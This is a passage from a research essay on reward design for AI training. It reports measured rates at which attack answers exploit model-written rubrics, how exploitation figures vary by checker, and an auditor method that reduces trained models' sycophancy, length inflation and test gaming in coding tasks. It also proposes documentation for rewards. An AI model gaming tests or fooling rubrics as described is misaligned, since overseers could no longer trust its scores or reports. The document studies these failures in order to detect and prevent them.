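Exploitation rates differed considerably among the eleven models that wrote rubrics. The table gives some of the rates on 150 tasks and on a harder set of 45, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed each one.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
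| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| One generic rubric for decisive, well-cited answers | – | 64% |
| Rubrics based on the certificates | – | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models did worse on the hard tasks than the generic rubric, which favoured decisive answers. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claim to make. Adding a sentence telling the model to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models tested, but they still failed on 22% to 49% of the hard tasks.

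Rubrics based on the certificates had no failures in 45 tasks, so a good rubric for these questions is possible. But the checker used the same certificates, so it would miss an error in a certificate. The absence of failures also depends on the attacker and checker used.

The measured exploitation rate depended heavily on the checker. In September 2026, the researchers kept 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, GPT-5.5's attack answers and the judge's scores the same, and changed only the checker. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash. The other two checkers flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, but this doesn't show which checker was right about the rest. GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, and the researchers found that these did depart from their certificates or sources. An exploitation rate therefore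 means little if the checker isn't named.

These rates also don't predict what training would do. In a smaller test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard questions without seeing the rubric. For five questions, none of its answers was honest, but for each of the other 13, the highest-scoring answer under Opus's rubric was honest. The rubric was useful for choosing among ordinary answers even though an attacker could defeat it. Training falls between these tests, because the learner doesn't read the rubric but moves toward whatever the rubric overrates.

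The mistake in the ivermectin rubric was plainly visible, so a doctor who read the rubric could have corrected it before training. But a training run may use thousands of rubrics, and someone who checks a few learns little about the rest. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, the attacker could exploit some but not all of the rubrics for 27 of the tasks.

### Checking what the reward produces

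The most direct check is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. This works for fitted rewards too, because it compares the agent's behaviour, rather than the reward, with the objective. But training takes time and compute, and the check only covers situations the agent encounters. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly chooses A while it is available, but once it isn't, the agent chooses C, the user's least preferred outcome.

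The agent also has to start from scratch. In the maze experiment, one method learned a reward and a policy together. Its policies did as well as agents trained on the objective, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did about five times worse. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures with rewards learned from preferences and recommend using retraining more often to test rewards.

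Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for the flaws deliberately. They train one model, the hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the auditor, learns to recognize the hacker's tricks from the reward model's internal activity, and the hacker also earns more when it fools the auditor. In the next stage, a new language model trains on the reward

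$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where *A* is the auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is genuine, and γ (not the discount here) sets how strongly doubt reduces the reward. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained separately for each problem.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: gives in when a user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
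| Helpfulness in the same test | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Passes hidden tests in coding tasks | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed most of the hacking without making the models less useful. But it is harder to apply where nobody knows the right answer, because Beigi and colleagues used task-specific measures to check its examples of genuine answers. It also needs access to the internals of a fixed reward model, so it can't audit a reward written as code.

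The method might also penalize answers that a designer deliberately rewards only to help the model learn. It picks as examples of hacking answers that score above the human-preferred answer and differ from the rejected one in an unusual way, and these answers could fit that description. The experiments didn't include such a reward.

An outsider without access to the reward can start from the trained model. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compare its outputs with those of the model before training and infer what reward would explain the change. They give each output *o* a list of numerical features φ(*o*) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ. The probability that training favoured output *o*⁺ over *o*⁻ is then

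$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}$$

where α sets how consistently the model follows the reward. Many sets of weights can explain the same outputs, so the method produces a range of likely weights and narrows it as more pairs arrive. It also flags prompts for which the remaining candidates disagree.

To test the inferred reward, Bou and colleagues used it to train the original model again. For a model trained to avoid toxic language, this reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. They also report success in a test of helpfulness.

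These conditions were favourable because the true reward was available for comparison and the toxicity test used outputs of only 20 tokens. A weighted sum may also be too simple for other objectives. More data doesn't always identify the reward. If the coin is always at the wall, any number of recordings will fit both a reward for coins and a reward for walls. To distinguish them, an auditor has to create situations in which the two rewards would lead to different behaviour.

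All outcome checks also depend on a sound description of the objective and on evidence that can reveal failure. During the work for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an AI judge scored videos in which the camera angle hid the result, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. People found these problems by watching the videos. Sometimes the objective itself is unclear. The two people who rated the robots agreed fairly well on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether the robot had done it naturally (0.54).

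Oversight is therefore still possible when the reward differs from the objective, but it relies on tests instead of a comparison that anyone can make by reading. The tests take more work, and their results apply only to the learners and situations tested. A careful designer would want many of these tests even if the reward matched the objective.

### A record to accompany the reward

An outsider can't repeat the tests without knowing how the designer trained the agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars and found only one that fully described the reward, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an episode. Eight teams explained how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error.

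*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a model for better documentation, a "Reward Report" that designers complete before deployment. The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers who owns the system, when the reward is in use, what it is for and why the designers chose reinforcement learning over alternatives such as a hand-designed policy. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), designers should also keep assessing the system after deployment.

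A model-written reward that differs from the objective needs more detail. The entries below are a proposal based on the evidence on fitted rewards, not an established standard. They use the example of the bird that sees the worm only when standing on it.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective, and how to score it | Worms eaten over the bird's life, counted by the simulator |
| Intended learner | A planner with unlimited lookahead that can't see distant worms or remember which corridors it has checked |
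| Reason for each departure | The reward for neglected actions stops the bird from returning to a corridor it has just emptied |
| Test conditions and results | 200 lives of 10,000 steps: 408.7 worms on average, compared with 1.09 when only eating earns reward |
| When to withdraw the reward | When the bird can see distant worms or remember its searches, or when a copy trained on the objective eats more |

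For a language model, the first entry would list the people whose judgement counts as the objective and say how often they check the model's answers. The entry on the learner should give the starting model, the algorithm and its settings, and how long it trained, because Booth and colleagues found that changing the discount or the algorithm almost completely reordered a set of rewards. The test conditions should include the exact verifier and the number of rewards the search tried, since the best of hundreds may have scored well partly by luck.

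The stated reasons need the most care if a language model writes them. The ivermectin rubric came with a clear but wrong explanation that 0.0% was "the only defensible packet-faithful answer". A designer can test a reason by removing the term, training a new agent and checking whether the predicted problem returns. For the bird, the designer would set the weight on neglected actions to zero and check whether it goes back to the empty corridor. The test takes one extra training run per term, which is practical for a robot whose reward has five terms but not for thousands of rubrics. Developers of language models could test a sample of rubrics this way, and have experts read the rubrics for questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

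The designer should set the conditions for withdrawing a reward before training, when they are less tempted to keep it because its scores are rising. They should also keep the record with the trained model after withdrawing the reward. Brown and Young's agents still valued features that no longer earned reward, so a later developer may need to know what the model learned to pursue.
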